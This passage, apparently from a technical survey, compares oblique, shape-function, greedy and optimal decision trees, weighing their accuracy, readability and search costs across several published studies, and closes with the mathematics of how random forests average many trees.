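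### What a reader has to take in

An oblique tree with fewer leaves can still contain more information, as Murthy and colleagues noted. For the dim stars and galaxies, OC1's average tree had 13 leaves and therefore 12 tests. If each test uses all 14 features, it has 14 weights and a threshold, so the tree contains 12 × 15 = 180 numbers. The true figure may be lower, since OC1 can use axis-aligned splits at some nodes. The average CART tree had about 29 tests, each with a feature and a threshold, for a total of about 59 items. The C4.5 tree had 78 leaves but only about 154 items.

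The difference is larger when a reader follows a single case. If both trees were evenly balanced, an object would pass through about four tests in the oblique tree and five in the CART tree. To check the result by hand, a reader would need about 60 numbers and 56 multiplications for the oblique tree, but only five simple comparisons for the CART tree. By Lipton's standard of simulatability, the CART tree is much easier to follow, even though it has more leaves.

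The counts can also be about equal. On the breast cancer data, OC1 needed fewer than two tests on average, or about 18 numbers with all nine features in use, while CART's trees contained about 21 items. Oblique trees therefore compete best on readability when there are few features and one or two splits separate nearly all the cases.

In *Multivariate Decision Trees*, Brodley and Utgoff (1995), who had earlier developed LMDT, tried to shorten the test at each node by removing unnecessary features. In one procedure, the program starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, as long as the split does not get worse. In another, it starts with none and adds the most useful feature at each step. The program can also prune a single feature from a test, whereas ordinary pruning removes the whole node. It then refits the remaining weights and checks the shorter test on cases it did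 not use for training.

Better weights also made the trees easier to read. Brodley and Utgoff predicted heart disease in 303 patients using the first procedure and several ways of fitting the weights. One method, which looks for the weights that classify the most training cases correctly, produced trees with an average of 3.6 tests and 38.6 features in total, counting repeats. Their accuracy was 78.5%. Fitting the weights by least squares produced trees with an average of 1.1 tests and 9.4 features and raised accuracy to 81.1%, but took about nine times as much computing time.

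An average of 1.1 tests means that the tree is usually a single weighted sum. It reads like a short scorecard and lacks the sequence of simple questions that makes an ordinary tree easy to explain. Brodley and Utgoff concluded that oblique tests generally improved accuracy across eight data sets.

### Training all the splits together

OC1 improves the search within a node but still builds the tree greedily from the top. Tree alternating optimization (TAO), which Miguel Carreira-Perpiñán and Pooya Tavallali introduced in 2018, goes back and revises every split. The oblique version works as follows:

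1. Start with a complete tree of a chosen depth and random weights at every node.
2. Take one node and the training cases that currently reach it. For each case, check whether the left or the right branch below would give the better prediction.
3. Fit a linear classifier that sends each case to its better branch. Cases for which both branches do equally well don't affect the result.
4. Do the same at the other nodes, and set each leaf's prediction to the most common class among its cases.
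5. Repeat for up to 30 passes, or until the training error stops falling.

Nodes at the same depth receive different cases, so TAO can improve them independently. A penalty on the weights pushes many of them to zero, and TAO removes any node whose weights are all zero. CART chooses each split to make the two resulting groups purer, whereas TAO chooses it to suit the rest of the current tree.

Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Greedy Algorithms for Decision Tree Optimization*, compared TAO with seven other methods on 20 classification data sets. The training sets ranged from 120 iris flowers to 78,823 sensor readings. They ran each method ten times where they could, and also tested an axis-aligned version of TAO that started from a CART tree. The table shows some results for both versions of TAO, with the number of leaves in parentheses.

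| Data set | Features | Axis-aligned TAO | Oblique TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 57 | 93.2% (50) | 93.3% (15) |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 95.9% (5) | 97.7% (8) |
| German credit | 20 | 73.4% (7) | 81.2% (3) |
| Balance scale | 4 | 82.2% (25) | 94.7% (10) |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 88.5% (900) | 94.7% (178) |

Oblique TAO was more accurate than axis-aligned TAO on 19 of the 20 data sets, with an average gain of 3.0 points. A few large gains raise that average, and the median gain was 1.8 points. The largest gain was 12.5 points on the balance-scale data, where the task is to predict which way a scale tips, given the weight and distance on each side. The prediction depends on comparing the two sides, which is hard to do with splits that each test one feature.

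Even with axis-aligned splits, TAO was on average 1.6 points more accurate than the widely used Python version of CART. The advantage of oblique TAO over CART therefore comes partly from revising the splits, but mostly from letting them slant.

The results for predicting numbers were similar. Oblique TAO had the smallest error on six of seven data sets. When estimating the position of a slice in a CT scan from 384 features, it reduced the typical error from 2.66 to 1.54 and the number of leaves from 700 to 75. But on aircraft-wing noise data, which has only five features, its error was 3.13, compared with 2.73 for axis-aligned TAO.

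Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe the oblique trees as small and interpretable. That is reasonable for the German credit tree, which has two or three tests, but hard to accept for the handwritten-digit tree, whose 177 tests on 784 pixels could contain almost 139,000 numbers. The axis-aligned tree has about 1,800 items. The weight penalty removes some of the oblique tree's numbers, but the study reports the number of leaves, not the number of remaining weights. Carreira-Perpiñán, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop the winning method.

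### A study where axis-aligned trees won

Setzu and Ruggieri (2023), in *Correlation and Unintended Biases on Univariate and Multivariate Decision Trees*, found nearly the opposite. They compared CART with an oblique tree on 57 data sets, and CART was at least as accurate on 49 of them, including at least six ties to three decimal places. Average test accuracy was 84.4% for CART and 72.0% for the oblique trees. The oblique trees were no smaller, with an average size of 59 compared with 57 for CART.

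Their explanation is that the usual benchmark data sets favour axis-aligned trees. They first tested this on artificial data with 1,000 cases and two features, controlling the angle of the boundary, the correlation between the features and the share of wrong labels. With a single split and no wrong labels, the two kinds of tree did equally well when the boundary was parallel to an axis, but the oblique split was much better at 45 degrees. The gap grew as the correlation increased, because more cases then lie close to the diagonal, where an axis-aligned split makes its mistakes.

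With a depth limit of 16, CART could approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of splits, and the gap became small, although CART's trees had up to 50% more nodes. When Setzu and Ruggieri gave 10% of the cases the wrong label, CART did better than the oblique trees. They attribute this to overfitting, since an oblique split can more easily fit wrongly labelled cases.

They next looked for these conditions in the real data. Correlations between features in the benchmark data sets were mostly weak, averaging 0.2 or less in half the data sets. To estimate the angle of the boundaries, they compared linear classifiers using pairs of features with classifiers using only one feature from each pair. Using both features improved accuracy by at least 2% in fewer than 16% of the pairs. They call this approximation weak because the true boundary may not be a line in any two features. Still, in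 the four data sets where oblique trees clearly did better, the features were more strongly correlated and the estimated boundaries more slanted than in the other data sets.

This may well explain why oblique trees gain little on many benchmarks, but not why they would lose by 12 points. At every node, the oblique program also tried CART's split and kept the purest candidate, so on data with axis-parallel boundaries it should usually have built a tree close to CART's.

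The program probably fitted or applied some of the oblique splits incorrectly. The oblique trees had an average training accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 93.2% for CART. Setzu and Ruggieri take this as a sign of overfitting, but overfitting raises training accuracy. Low accuracy on both training and test cases means that a model fits poorly. On the diabetes data, the oblique tree was right for 37.0% of the test cases, while predicting "no diabetes" for every woman would be right for about 65%. A tree whose leaves predict the most common class among their training cases should very rarely do so badly.

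### Why the results differ

Several data sets appear in more than one study, so the results on them can be compared directly. Each entry below lists the accuracy of the axis-aligned tree first, then that of the oblique tree.

| Data set | Murthy and colleagues | Zharmagambetov and colleagues | Setzu and Ruggieri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.5%, 96.2% | 95.9%, 97.7% | 94.8%, 91.9% |
| Diabetes | 73.8%, 74.4% | not tested | 71.4%, 37.0% |
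| Blood donation | not tested | 79.0%, 80.4% | 77.3%, 49.3% |
| German credit | not tested | 73.4%, 81.2% | 69.5%, 69.5% |
| Spam e-mail | not tested | 93.2%, 93.3% | 90.4%, 66.9% |

The studies prepared the data somewhat differently, but their axis-aligned results are within about four points of each other, while their oblique results differ by up to 37 points. The data sets are the same, so their supposed preference for axis-aligned boundaries cannot explain the disagreement. Much of it must come from differences in the quality of the oblique search.

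In 2021, Zharmagambetov and colleagues ran the original OC1 program and found it less accurate than the Python version of CART on 18 of their 20 data sets. On breast cancer it reached 81.1%, compared with 96.2% in the 1994 tests. Its training accuracy was only 83.0%, so it was failing to fit even the data it was trained on. One likely reason is that they allowed OC1 to use only oblique splits, whereas it normally uses an axis-aligned split whenever that is purer.

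Another way to separate the effect of split shape from that of the search is to compare trees found by a much more thorough search. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (Xi He, 2025) presents an algorithm that can find the oblique tree of a given size with the fewest training errors if the problem is small enough. On artificial data produced by oblique trees with two splits, its trees reached 97.2% test accuracy when 5% of the training labels were wrong, compared with 89.9% for optimal axis-aligned trees of depth two. With 25% wrong labels, the figures were 95.7% and 87.1%.

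Noise therefore did not remove the advantage here, although it did in Setzu and Ruggieri's experiments. The size limit is a plausible reason, because a tree with two or three oblique splits can fit far fewer wrong labels than one with a depth limit of 16.

For eight of the thirty real data sets in the study, Xi He compared trees with three oblique tests and optimal axis-aligned trees of depth two, which also have at most three tests. The oblique trees had higher test accuracy on six, tied on one and did worse on one. The largest gain was about 27 points, on data about caesarean births. That data set has only 72 cases, so a single case in a test group is worth about seven points. On the data set where the two tied, which concerns types of glass, the oblique tree was seven points better on the training cases. It had fitted patterns that did not carry over to new ones. (A complete search is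 infeasible with as many features as some of these data sets have, so the oblique trees were not necessarily the best possible.)

TAO's gains also varied with the kind of data. They were largest on average for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Zharmagambetov and colleagues expected oblique trees to do best with many correlated features, and Setzu and Ruggieri's results on artificial data agree with this. Even with TAO, the gains were less than two points on several ordinary tables whose columns have separate meanings. People most often want a readable tree for tables of this kind.

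Researchers are still working on the search problem. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) presents DTSemNet, which trains oblique trees with the gradient methods used for neural networks. Small oblique trees are generally harder to train well, because each split matters more. On six of 14 data sets, an earlier gradient method needed a larger tree than DTSemNet to reach its best accuracy.

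### Limiting each split to two features

A reader can plot a split on two features as a line on a chart. Laack (2025), in *CART-ELC*, tested whether such splits are enough on the six data sets that OC1 had used. When limited to two features per split, the program draws a line through every pair of training cases for every pair of features, and keeps the line that best separates the classes. It may miss the best split overall, since the best line need not pass through two training cases, but it does not get stuck at a locally best split as OC1 can.

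On the dim stars and galaxies, the trees averaged 95.2% accuracy with 9.8 leaves, compared with 95.0% and 13 leaves for OC1. If each test counts as two features, two weights and a threshold, a tree of that size contains about 44 items, fewer than the 59 in CART's tree and the 180 in a full oblique tree. On breast cancer, a single test on at most two features classified 96.3% of patients correctly, about the same as OC1 with all nine features available. Laack limited each test to two features on every dataset except iris, where the limit was four.

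These results are encouraging for readable oblique trees, but the comparison somewhat favors the new program. Laack copied the scores for OC1, CART and C4.5 from the 1994 study and chose the new program's depth and feature limit using the same test cases used to score it. Choosing the best of several settings this way makes accuracy look slightly too high. The difference from OC1 was statistically significant only for housing, where accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.5%. The evidence therefore suggests that trees with two features per split can match full oblique trees on these data, but gives little reason to think they do better.

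The method is also slow. On the dim objects, the first split alone has about 500 million candidates, and the program must check each against more than 3,000 training cases. Allowing three features made most of the experiments require too much computation. Chi's trade-off between the number of features per split and computing time is already severe at this scale.

### Curves in place of straight cuts

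Ordinary trees can need several tests to capture a relationship that involves only one feature. For example, a body temperature can be dangerous if it is too low or too high, so a tree needs two tests to separate the safe range in the middle. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, replaced the threshold at each node with a curve that can send several separate ranges of a feature to the same branch. A plot shows the ranges that go left in one colour and those that go right in another.

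Their program, ShapeCART, first grows a small CART tree on a single feature to divide its values into intervals. It then assigns each interval to the left or right branch, changing one assignment at a time to make the groups purer. It does this for every feature and uses the one that gives the purest groups. They proved that there is no limit to how many nodes such a tree can save on suitable data. If the class alternates many times along one feature, an ordinary tree needs another test for every change, while a single curve can cover them all.

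A curve in one feature helps little with a slanted boundary, because it cannot compare one feature with another. Upadhya and Cohen therefore also tested nodes that split on a region defined by two features, which a reader can view as a coloured map. They used 26 data sets and trees of depth two to six, and the average test accuracies were as follows.

| What each node can use | Data sets | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
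|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one feature (CART) | 26 | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Curve in one feature | 26 | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| Straight line in two features | 23 | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Curved region in two features | 23 | 89.1% | 91.3% |

The straight-line method ran out of memory on three data sets, so the averages for one feature can't be compared with those for two. Within each pair of rows, curves added about one point of accuracy with one feature and 1.5 to 1.7 points with two. Some data sets showed a larger benefit than these averages suggest. On data about electricity prices and eye movements during reading, a tree of depth two with curved regions was about as accurate as a tree of depth six with straight lines.

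Such a tree, like OC1's, has fewer nodes because each node does more. In the eye-movement tree with one-feature curves, three of the nodes would each take at least three more tests in an ordinary tree. A plot of one feature is probably much easier to understand than 14 weights, since it shows the values that lead to each branch and requires no arithmetic. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that a plot takes more effort to read than a threshold, and they have not yet tested the plots with users.

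## How depth and the search for small trees affect accuracy

An axis-aligned tree can be inaccurate even on data that its splits could fit perfectly, because the search fails to find those splits. For example, a two-by-two checkerboard divides the unit square into four equal squares, and a point belongs to class 1 if exactly one of its two coordinates is above 0.5. A tree that splits at x₁ = 0.5 and then splits each half at x₂ = 0.5 has four leaves and makes no errors.

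### A first split that gains nothing

Half of every vertical line across the checkerboard lies in class 1 and half in class 0, so a vertical cut at any position produces two evenly mixed groups. The same is true of any horizontal cut. The first split therefore leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5. A greedy program that requires every split to reduce impurity stops at the root and misclassifies half of the square.

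CART may split anyway, but chance imbalances in the sample then determine where. Suppose it cuts at x₁ = 0.3. The best next split in both parts is x₂ = 0.5, which leaves no errors on the left. On the right, the classes in the strip between x₁ = 0.3 and x₁ = 0.5 are the reverse of those beside it, so a tree limited to depth two misclassifies the whole strip, which is 20% of the square. A third level corrects these errors, but the tree then has six leaves, although four would be enough.

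Irrelevant features make the problem much worse. Suppose the class depends in the same way on two of 20 yes-or-no features. The first split is then close to a random choice, with a one in ten chance of using a relevant feature. If the first split uses an irrelevant feature, a greedy tree of depth two does no better than guessing. The greedy tree's average accuracy is therefore about 55%, although a perfect tree of that depth exists. With 100 features, the average is 51%.

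Chi cites proofs that trees grown with single-feature splits are inconsistent on this problem, meaning that their error may not approach the minimum no matter how much data they have. Chi infers that such splits are insufficient regardless of computing time. The inference holds for greedy trees, but the four-leaf tree uses only single-feature splits, and a program that compares complete trees can find it.

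### What extra depth gives and costs

Making a tree five levels deeper adds at most five tests to the explanation of one decision, but it can multiply the number of leaves by 32, so each leaf gets fewer training cases on average. The table assumes that 1,000 training cases are spread evenly over the leaves of a full tree. The last column also assumes that all the cases in a leaf truly belong to one class, but that one training label in five is wrong.

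| Depth | Leaves | Training cases per leaf | Chance that a leaf predicts the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | about 31 | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 256 | about 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 | 20% |

When a leaf holds 31 cases, the correct labels are almost always in the majority, but a tree with one case per leaf copies every mistake in the data. A real tree can do worse than these figures because a greedy program favors splits that isolate the wrong labels. Each extra level also requires twice as much data to keep the same number of cases per leaf, so the depth that the data can support grows only slowly with the amount of data.

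### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

A better search could find a small tree that greedy search misses, but Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard. To see why, suppose a data set contains one healthy person with no symptoms and six patients. Patients 1, 2 and 3 have a fever, patients 4, 5 and 6 have a cough, and patients 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a rash.

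The healthy person answers no to every test. To separate this person from all the patients, the tests along that path must include at least one symptom of each patient. The smallest tree therefore has as many tests as the smallest set of symptoms that covers every patient. Here that set is fever and cough, so two tests are enough. CART tests for the rash first because that splits off the largest pure group. This leaves patients 1 and 6, who have no symptom in common, so CART needs three tests.

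Finding the smallest covering set for hundreds of symptoms and thousands of patients is NP-hard. A fast method for finding the smallest tree would also solve that problem. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so programs can still be fast enough on many real data sets when the tree has to be small.

### Searching without trying every tree

The number of possible trees is enormous even at low depths. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 120,000 full trees of depth two, 640 billion of depth three and 1.5 × 10²⁵ of depth four. (Optimal-tree programs usually turn a numeric feature into several yes-or-no features first, such as "age below 30" and "age below 40".)

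Dynamic programming avoids most of this work. Once the first split has divided the cases, the best subtree for the left group does not depend on how the right group is split. A program can therefore solve the two problems separately and add the results, instead of trying every combination of left and right subtrees. For depth four and 50 features, this reduces the work to about 44 million evaluations of a final split. Splitting on age and then income also produces the same groups as splitting on income and then age, so the program stores its answers and solves the problem only once for each group.

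Bounds reduce the work further. GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), a program from 2020 that Rudin helped develop, looks for the tree with the lowest value of

cost = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is a charge for each leaf. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe the bounds it starts from. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and λ is 0.01, so that an extra leaf has to prevent more than ten errors to be worthwhile.

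1. Splitting on existing loans creates two groups that would make 13 errors between them if both became leaves. The cost would be 0.013 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.033. The best tree that starts with this test costs at most that much.
2. Splitting on age creates two groups that each contain at least 200 approvals and 200 refusals. Making either group a leaf would cost at least 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21.
3. Splitting one of the age groups again would create at least two leaves, which cost 0.02 even if they make no errors. Each age group therefore costs at least 0.02, and the two together cost at least 0.04.
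4. Since 0.04 is more than 0.033, no tree that starts with the age test can be optimal.

The program can discard all of those trees without building them, which saves up to about 884,000 evaluations with 50 features and a depth limit of four. It then searches below the loan test and the other candidates, tightening the bounds until the lowest possible objective value equals that of a tree it has found. That tree is provably optimal for the training data, the chosen λ and the depth limit.

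STreeD, another program based on dynamic programming, can handle large data sets if the trees are shallow. In tests on artificial data, it found optimal trees of depth four within minutes for a million cases with 150 yes-or-no features. With 300 features, it took more than two hours for 100,000 cases. The number of cases affects the running time much less than the number of features and the depth do, because the time grows in proportion to the number of cases but exponentially with the size of the tree.

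### Searching only the top of the tree

Babbar and colleagues' own program, SPLIT (Sparse Lookahead for Interpretable Trees), saves time by being greedy only near the leaves. With a depth limit of five, it works as follows:

1. Consider the possible combinations of splits in the top two levels, using bounds to rule out as many as possible.
2. Complete each remaining candidate with greedy splits, and calculate the cost of the whole tree.
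3. Keep the top two levels of the cheapest tree.
4. Replace the greedy splits below them with optimal subtrees.

On the checkerboard, looking ahead one level is enough. SPLIT tries a first cut at x₁ = 0.5, finds that greedy splits can then complete the tree without error, and keeps the cut. Babbar and colleagues proved that for any depth limit there are problems on which SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while a greedy tree's accuracy stays close to 50%.

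To see why the shortcut works on real data, they also listed all the nearly optimal trees for six data sets and checked what share of the splits matched the greedy choice. The share generally rose towards the leaves, where a poor choice affects only a few cases and later splits rather than all of them, as it does at the root.

On bicycle rental data from Washington, DC, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about ten, and a simpler version called LicketySPLIT about one. Their trees performed similarly on test data. SPLIT does not prove that its tree is optimal. It can also be slower than GOSDT when λ is high enough to allow only very small trees, although all the programs then finish in about a second.

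### Greedy and optimal trees on 109 data sets

The largest comparison of greedy and optimal search is *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, by van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed STreeD. They used 109 two-class data sets, each with 250 to 100,000 cases and at most 50 features. They divided each numeric feature at ten thresholds and gave CART and STreeD the same yes-or-no features, so that any difference would come from the search. They chose tree size by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, tuning the number of tests for STreeD and the penalty for each leaf for CART.

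The optimal trees had higher average test accuracy at every depth limit. A repeat of the comparison used the original numeric features and a different optimal-tree program, which finished within 24 hours on 92 of the data sets.

| Depth limit for both programs | Average gain from optimal search, 109 data sets | Average gain with original numeric features, 92 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
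| 4 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | not tested |

The gains were statistically significant on the 109 data sets but not on the 92, where they were nearly as large. When the group scored the programs by balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, optimal trees of depth five were 0.9 points better on average. CART still had the better average rank, because it won by a few points on more of the data sets, while the optimal trees won by a lot on a few.

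CART without a depth limit had the highest average accuracy, but it was only marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, and its trees were five times as large. A better search therefore mostly makes trees smaller, and raises accuracy only when tree size is limited.

This partly supports Rudin's reply that the B Breiman gave trees for prediction applied to CART rather than to trees in general. A better search finds small, accurate trees that CART misses, but on average they are no more accurate than the large trees CART grows. They are unlikely to match a forest on a task like Breiman's letter recognition.

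To compare size and accuracy together, van der Linden and colleagues also averaged the test error over all size limits from one to 16 leaves. The optimal trees had a significantly lower average error than CART's. In the three data sets they plotted, the difference was largest at small sizes and disappeared once both programs were allowed enough leaves.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than CART trees. In 2021, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, whose oblique trees did well in the tests described earlier, found that CART often beat optimal trees, and questioned whether those trees should be called optimal.

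The size limits explain most of the disagreement. Bertsimas and Dunn gave both programs the same depth limit. Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to depth 30 but used results for optimal trees no deeper than four. They also ran GOSDT with a penalty per leaf so high that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the claim of one to two points is correct if it includes the words "for a given depth limit".

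The penalty per leaf, λ, is easy to set too high. With two classes, a single-leaf tree misclassifies at most half of the training cases, so its penalized error is at most 0.5 + λ. A perfect tree with L leaves has a penalized error of L × λ. If someone sets λ to 0.1 to allow trees with up to ten leaves, a perfect ten-leaf tree has a penalized error of 1.0 and a single-leaf tree has at most 0.6, so GOSDT would never return the perfect tree.

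Some researchers also compared a carefully tuned CART with untuned optimal trees. This matters because a program that searches for an optimal tree uses every leaf it is allowed if that reduces the training error, even when it is fitting noise. Van der Linden and colleagues tried five ways of tuning optimal trees, including limits on depth, on the number of tests and on the number of cases per leaf. All five gave about the same accuracy, which was higher than without tuning. Limiting only the depth was fastest but led to larger trees.

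### More data and more noise

Another theory was that greedy trees catch up as the data grow. In 1995, Murthy and Steven Salzberg found that greedy trees came closer to the true tree with more noise-free data. Van der Linden and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data generated by random trees of depth three. Optimal trees were more accurate with fewer than 1,000 cases, but above that both methods reached 100% accuracy, though CART used 11 leaves and the optimal trees used eight. With a depth limit, CART levelled off at 98%, and even a limit of four was too low for it to recover a tree of depth three.

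More data cannot solve this problem, because if a misleading split gives the purest groups in the whole population, CART will choose it whether it is trained on a thousand cases or a million. Adding irrelevant features also made CART's trees larger and less accurate, while the optimal trees remained as accurate as before.

A third concern was that a thorough search finds more accidental patterns. Thomas Dietterich argued in 1995 that this made optimal trees more likely to overfit. Van der Linden and colleagues found that this was true only when the trees were not tuned. On small samples from three large data sets, untuned optimal trees of depth three were less accurate than CART trees of the same depth. After tuning, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate.

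They were also more accurate than CART at every level of label noise in the data from artificial trees. When much of the data had wrong labels, CART without a depth limit grew far larger trees and did worst, even with its own tuning. Choosing a simpler tree whenever its cross-validation error was close to the best made CART's trees much smaller but significantly reduced accuracy in experiments where overfitting had not been a problem.

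These comparisons cover axis-aligned trees only. Van der Linden and colleagues advise caution in applying them to oblique trees.

### Choosing a split criterion to suit the data

Greedy programs need a measure such as Gini impurity because training accuracy is a poor guide to individual splits. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants got credit, and a split produces one group of 50 with no approvals and another of 50 with 20. Most applicants in both groups were denied, so the tree still predicts "deny" for everyone. It makes 20 errors both before and after the split, and its accuracy doesn't change. Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24, reflecting that one group is now pure and the other is easier to divide.

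An optimal program can judge the finished tree by its accuracy, so it doesn't need a substitute such as Gini impurity. In tests with a depth limit of four, van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees predicted new cases best when the program maximised training accuracy, and significantly worse when it minimised Gini impurity over the whole tree. Greedy trees predicted better with Gini impurity than with training accuracy.

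Gini impurity is only one of several measures that a greedy program can use. Entropy, another common one, comes from information theory and equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of class i. The two can disagree. Take 1,000 cases, half in each class, and compare these splits:

| Split | First group | Second group | Average Gini impurity | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 and 100 | 100 and 400 | 0.320 | 0.722 |
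| B | 250 and 0 | 250 and 500 | 0.333 | 0.689 |

Split A scores better on Gini impurity and makes fewer errors immediately. Split B scores better on entropy, which gives more weight to a completely pure group. Neither choice is always better, because the result depends on how well later splits can separate the remaining cases.

Maria-Florina Balcan and Dravyansh Sharma therefore proposed choosing the measure from the data, in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Trees* (2025). They defined a family of measures with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

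g(p₁, …, p_c) = C/(α − 1) × (1 − (p₁^α + … + p_c^α)^β)

where c is the number of classes and C is a constant that does not affect the choice of split. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives Gini impurity. With β = 1, the measure approaches entropy as α approaches 1. Other values give measures between these two or beyond them.

Balcan and Sharma grew trees of depth five without pruning on several standard data sets, and tried a large grid of values for α and β. The best values varied greatly between data sets, and well-chosen values gave significantly more accurate trees than Gini impurity or entropy. This is compatible with the results on 109 data sets, where the usual measures did about equally well on average for greedy trees, because a measure can be best on one data set and worst on another without having an overall advantage.

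They also proved how many data sets from a field, such as records from different hospitals, are enough to choose α and β reliably for the whole field. The number grows in proportion to the size of the tree and to 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy the user is willing to lose compared with the best possible α and β. For a loss of five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400. Few users have that many related data sets, so most would have to tune the measure by cross-validation on a single one, without this guarantee.

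Pruning can be tuned in the same way, since CART's penalty per leaf is also an adjustable number. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Trees* includes guarantees for learning this penalty from related data sets. The program can tune the split measure and the pruning together, with an objective that rewards both accuracy and small size. This keeps the speed of a greedy search, but it cannot help on the checkerboard, where the groups after the first split are evenly mixed whichever measure in the family is used.

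### Where accuracy levels off

Raising the depth limit helps most when the tree is very shallow. In Upadhya and Cohen's tests, CART gained an average of 3.5 points between depths three and six. Bertsimas and Dunn found that CART with a depth limit of ten was negligibly better than their optimal trees of depth four.

Across the 109 data sets, the accuracy of optimal trees seems to level off at around depth five on average, since much larger CART trees, grown without a depth limit, were only slightly more accurate. CART's accuracy levels off later: at depth five it was 1.7 points below that of the optimal trees, and so at least 1.7 points below what CART achieved without a limit. Someone who wants a tree of depth three to five therefore has more reason to use an optimal search than someone who accepts a large tree.

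The point at which more depth stops helping varies widely between data sets. On data about electricity prices, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred when both were trained on 10,000 cases. CART kept improving with more data. It also kept improving on two larger data sets, one about forest cover (566,602 cases) and one about particle physics (940,160 cases), and its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes.

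Accuracy also levels off later when the boundary between classes is slanted. When van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial data with a straight boundary at a random angle and little noise, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the depth-limited optimal trees, because it could keep adding steps to approximate the boundary, though most of the later steps added little accuracy. With more noise, the optimal trees did better relative to CART, because many of CART's extra leaves fit wrong labels.

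## What averaging many trees does to the boundary

Adding leaves to a tree makes the steps in its staircase boundary smaller. Averaging several trees also smooths the boundary, because trees with steps in different places misclassify different points, and a vote among them cancels many of the errors. The diagonal in the unit square shows how large this effect can be.

### A vote among a hundred staircases

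Suppose each of 100 trees divides the square into vertical strips of width 1/4, with the strips starting at a random position in each tree. Within each strip, the tree predicts class 1 above the height where the diagonal crosses the strip's middle and class 0 below it.

On the vertical line x₁ = 0.5, one tree may have a strip from 0.40 to 0.65 and therefore a step at height 0.525. Another may have a strip from 0.30 to 0.55 and a step at 0.425. Because the starting position is random, the step is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/8 below the diagonal to 1/8 above it. Its average distance from the diagonal is 1/16, so a single tree misclassifies about 6.25% of the square.

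Now take a point at a height δ above the diagonal, where δ is less than 1/8. A tree misclassifies this point if its step is higher still, which happens with probability

(1/8 − δ) / (1/4) = 1/2 − 4δ

At δ = 0.03, each tree has a 38% chance of being wrong, but a majority of 100 independent trees is wrong less than 1% of the time. Very close to the diagonal the vote helps less. At δ = 0.01, each tree is wrong 46% of the time and the majority about 21% of the time. Adding up these chances over all distances on both sides of the diagonal, and treating the number of wrong votes as a bell curve, gives

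error ≈ w / √(2πN)

where w is the width of the strips and N is the number of trees. For w = 1/4 and N = 100, the error is 1.0%.

This idealised calculation assumes that every tree is fitted to the exact position of the diagonal. It also ignores the edges of the square; accounting for them would lower the single tree's error to about 6.0%. Most importantly, it assumes that the trees place their strips independently. If all 100 trees had the same strips, they would cast the same votes and the error would stay at 6.25%. Trees grown from the same data tend to have this problem to some degree.

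Voting also takes many more leaves than a single tree to approximate a diagonal boundary. The ensemble here has 900 leaves, nine per tree, while a single tree needs only 50 for an error of 1%. Halving the error takes four times as many trees in the ensemble but only twice as many leaves in a single tree.

Ensembles help more when there are many features and few cases. With ten features and 10,000 cases, as in the earlier Mondrian example, a single tree has to keep its leaves wide so that each contains enough cases for a reliable average. If the outcome rises steadily with some feature, the average in a wide leaf is too high for cases at the low end and too low for cases at the high end. In another tree, the same case may sit at the opposite end of its leaf. If its position varies randomly from tree to tree, averaging the trees cancels these errors on average for a straight-line relationship,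 except near the edges of the data, while keeping the leaves wide.

In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) tested an extreme example with ten classes, 1,000 training cases and 1,000 yes-or-no features that each carried very little information. The trees in one forest were wrong 60% of the time on average, but a vote among 2,000 of them was wrong only 2.8% of the time. The lowest possible error rate was 1.0%.

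### How much averaging can remove

Suppose that N trees each predict a number, that each prediction has variance σ² across different training samples, and that any two trees have correlation ρ. The variance of their average includes N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N², which comes to

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Averaging more trees reduces only the part of the variance that the trees don't share. If each tree has a variance of 1 and any two trees have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten trees brings the variance down to 0.37 and averaging 100 brings it to 0.307, but no number of trees can bring it below 0.3. With 100 uncorrelated trees, the variance would be 0.01. So after the first hundred or so trees, making them less alike helps more than adding more of them.

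For classification, Breiman proved a similar bound on the error of a large forest:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²

Here s is the trees' strength, the average lead of the correct class over its closest rival in the vote. The correlation ρ now measures how much the trees are right and wrong on the same cases. With two classes and trees that are right 80% of the time, s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If ρ is 0.2, the bound is about 36%, higher than a single tree's 20% error. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and used it mainly as a guide. It implies that a good forest needs trees that are individually accurate but make different mistakes.

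### Bagging and random features

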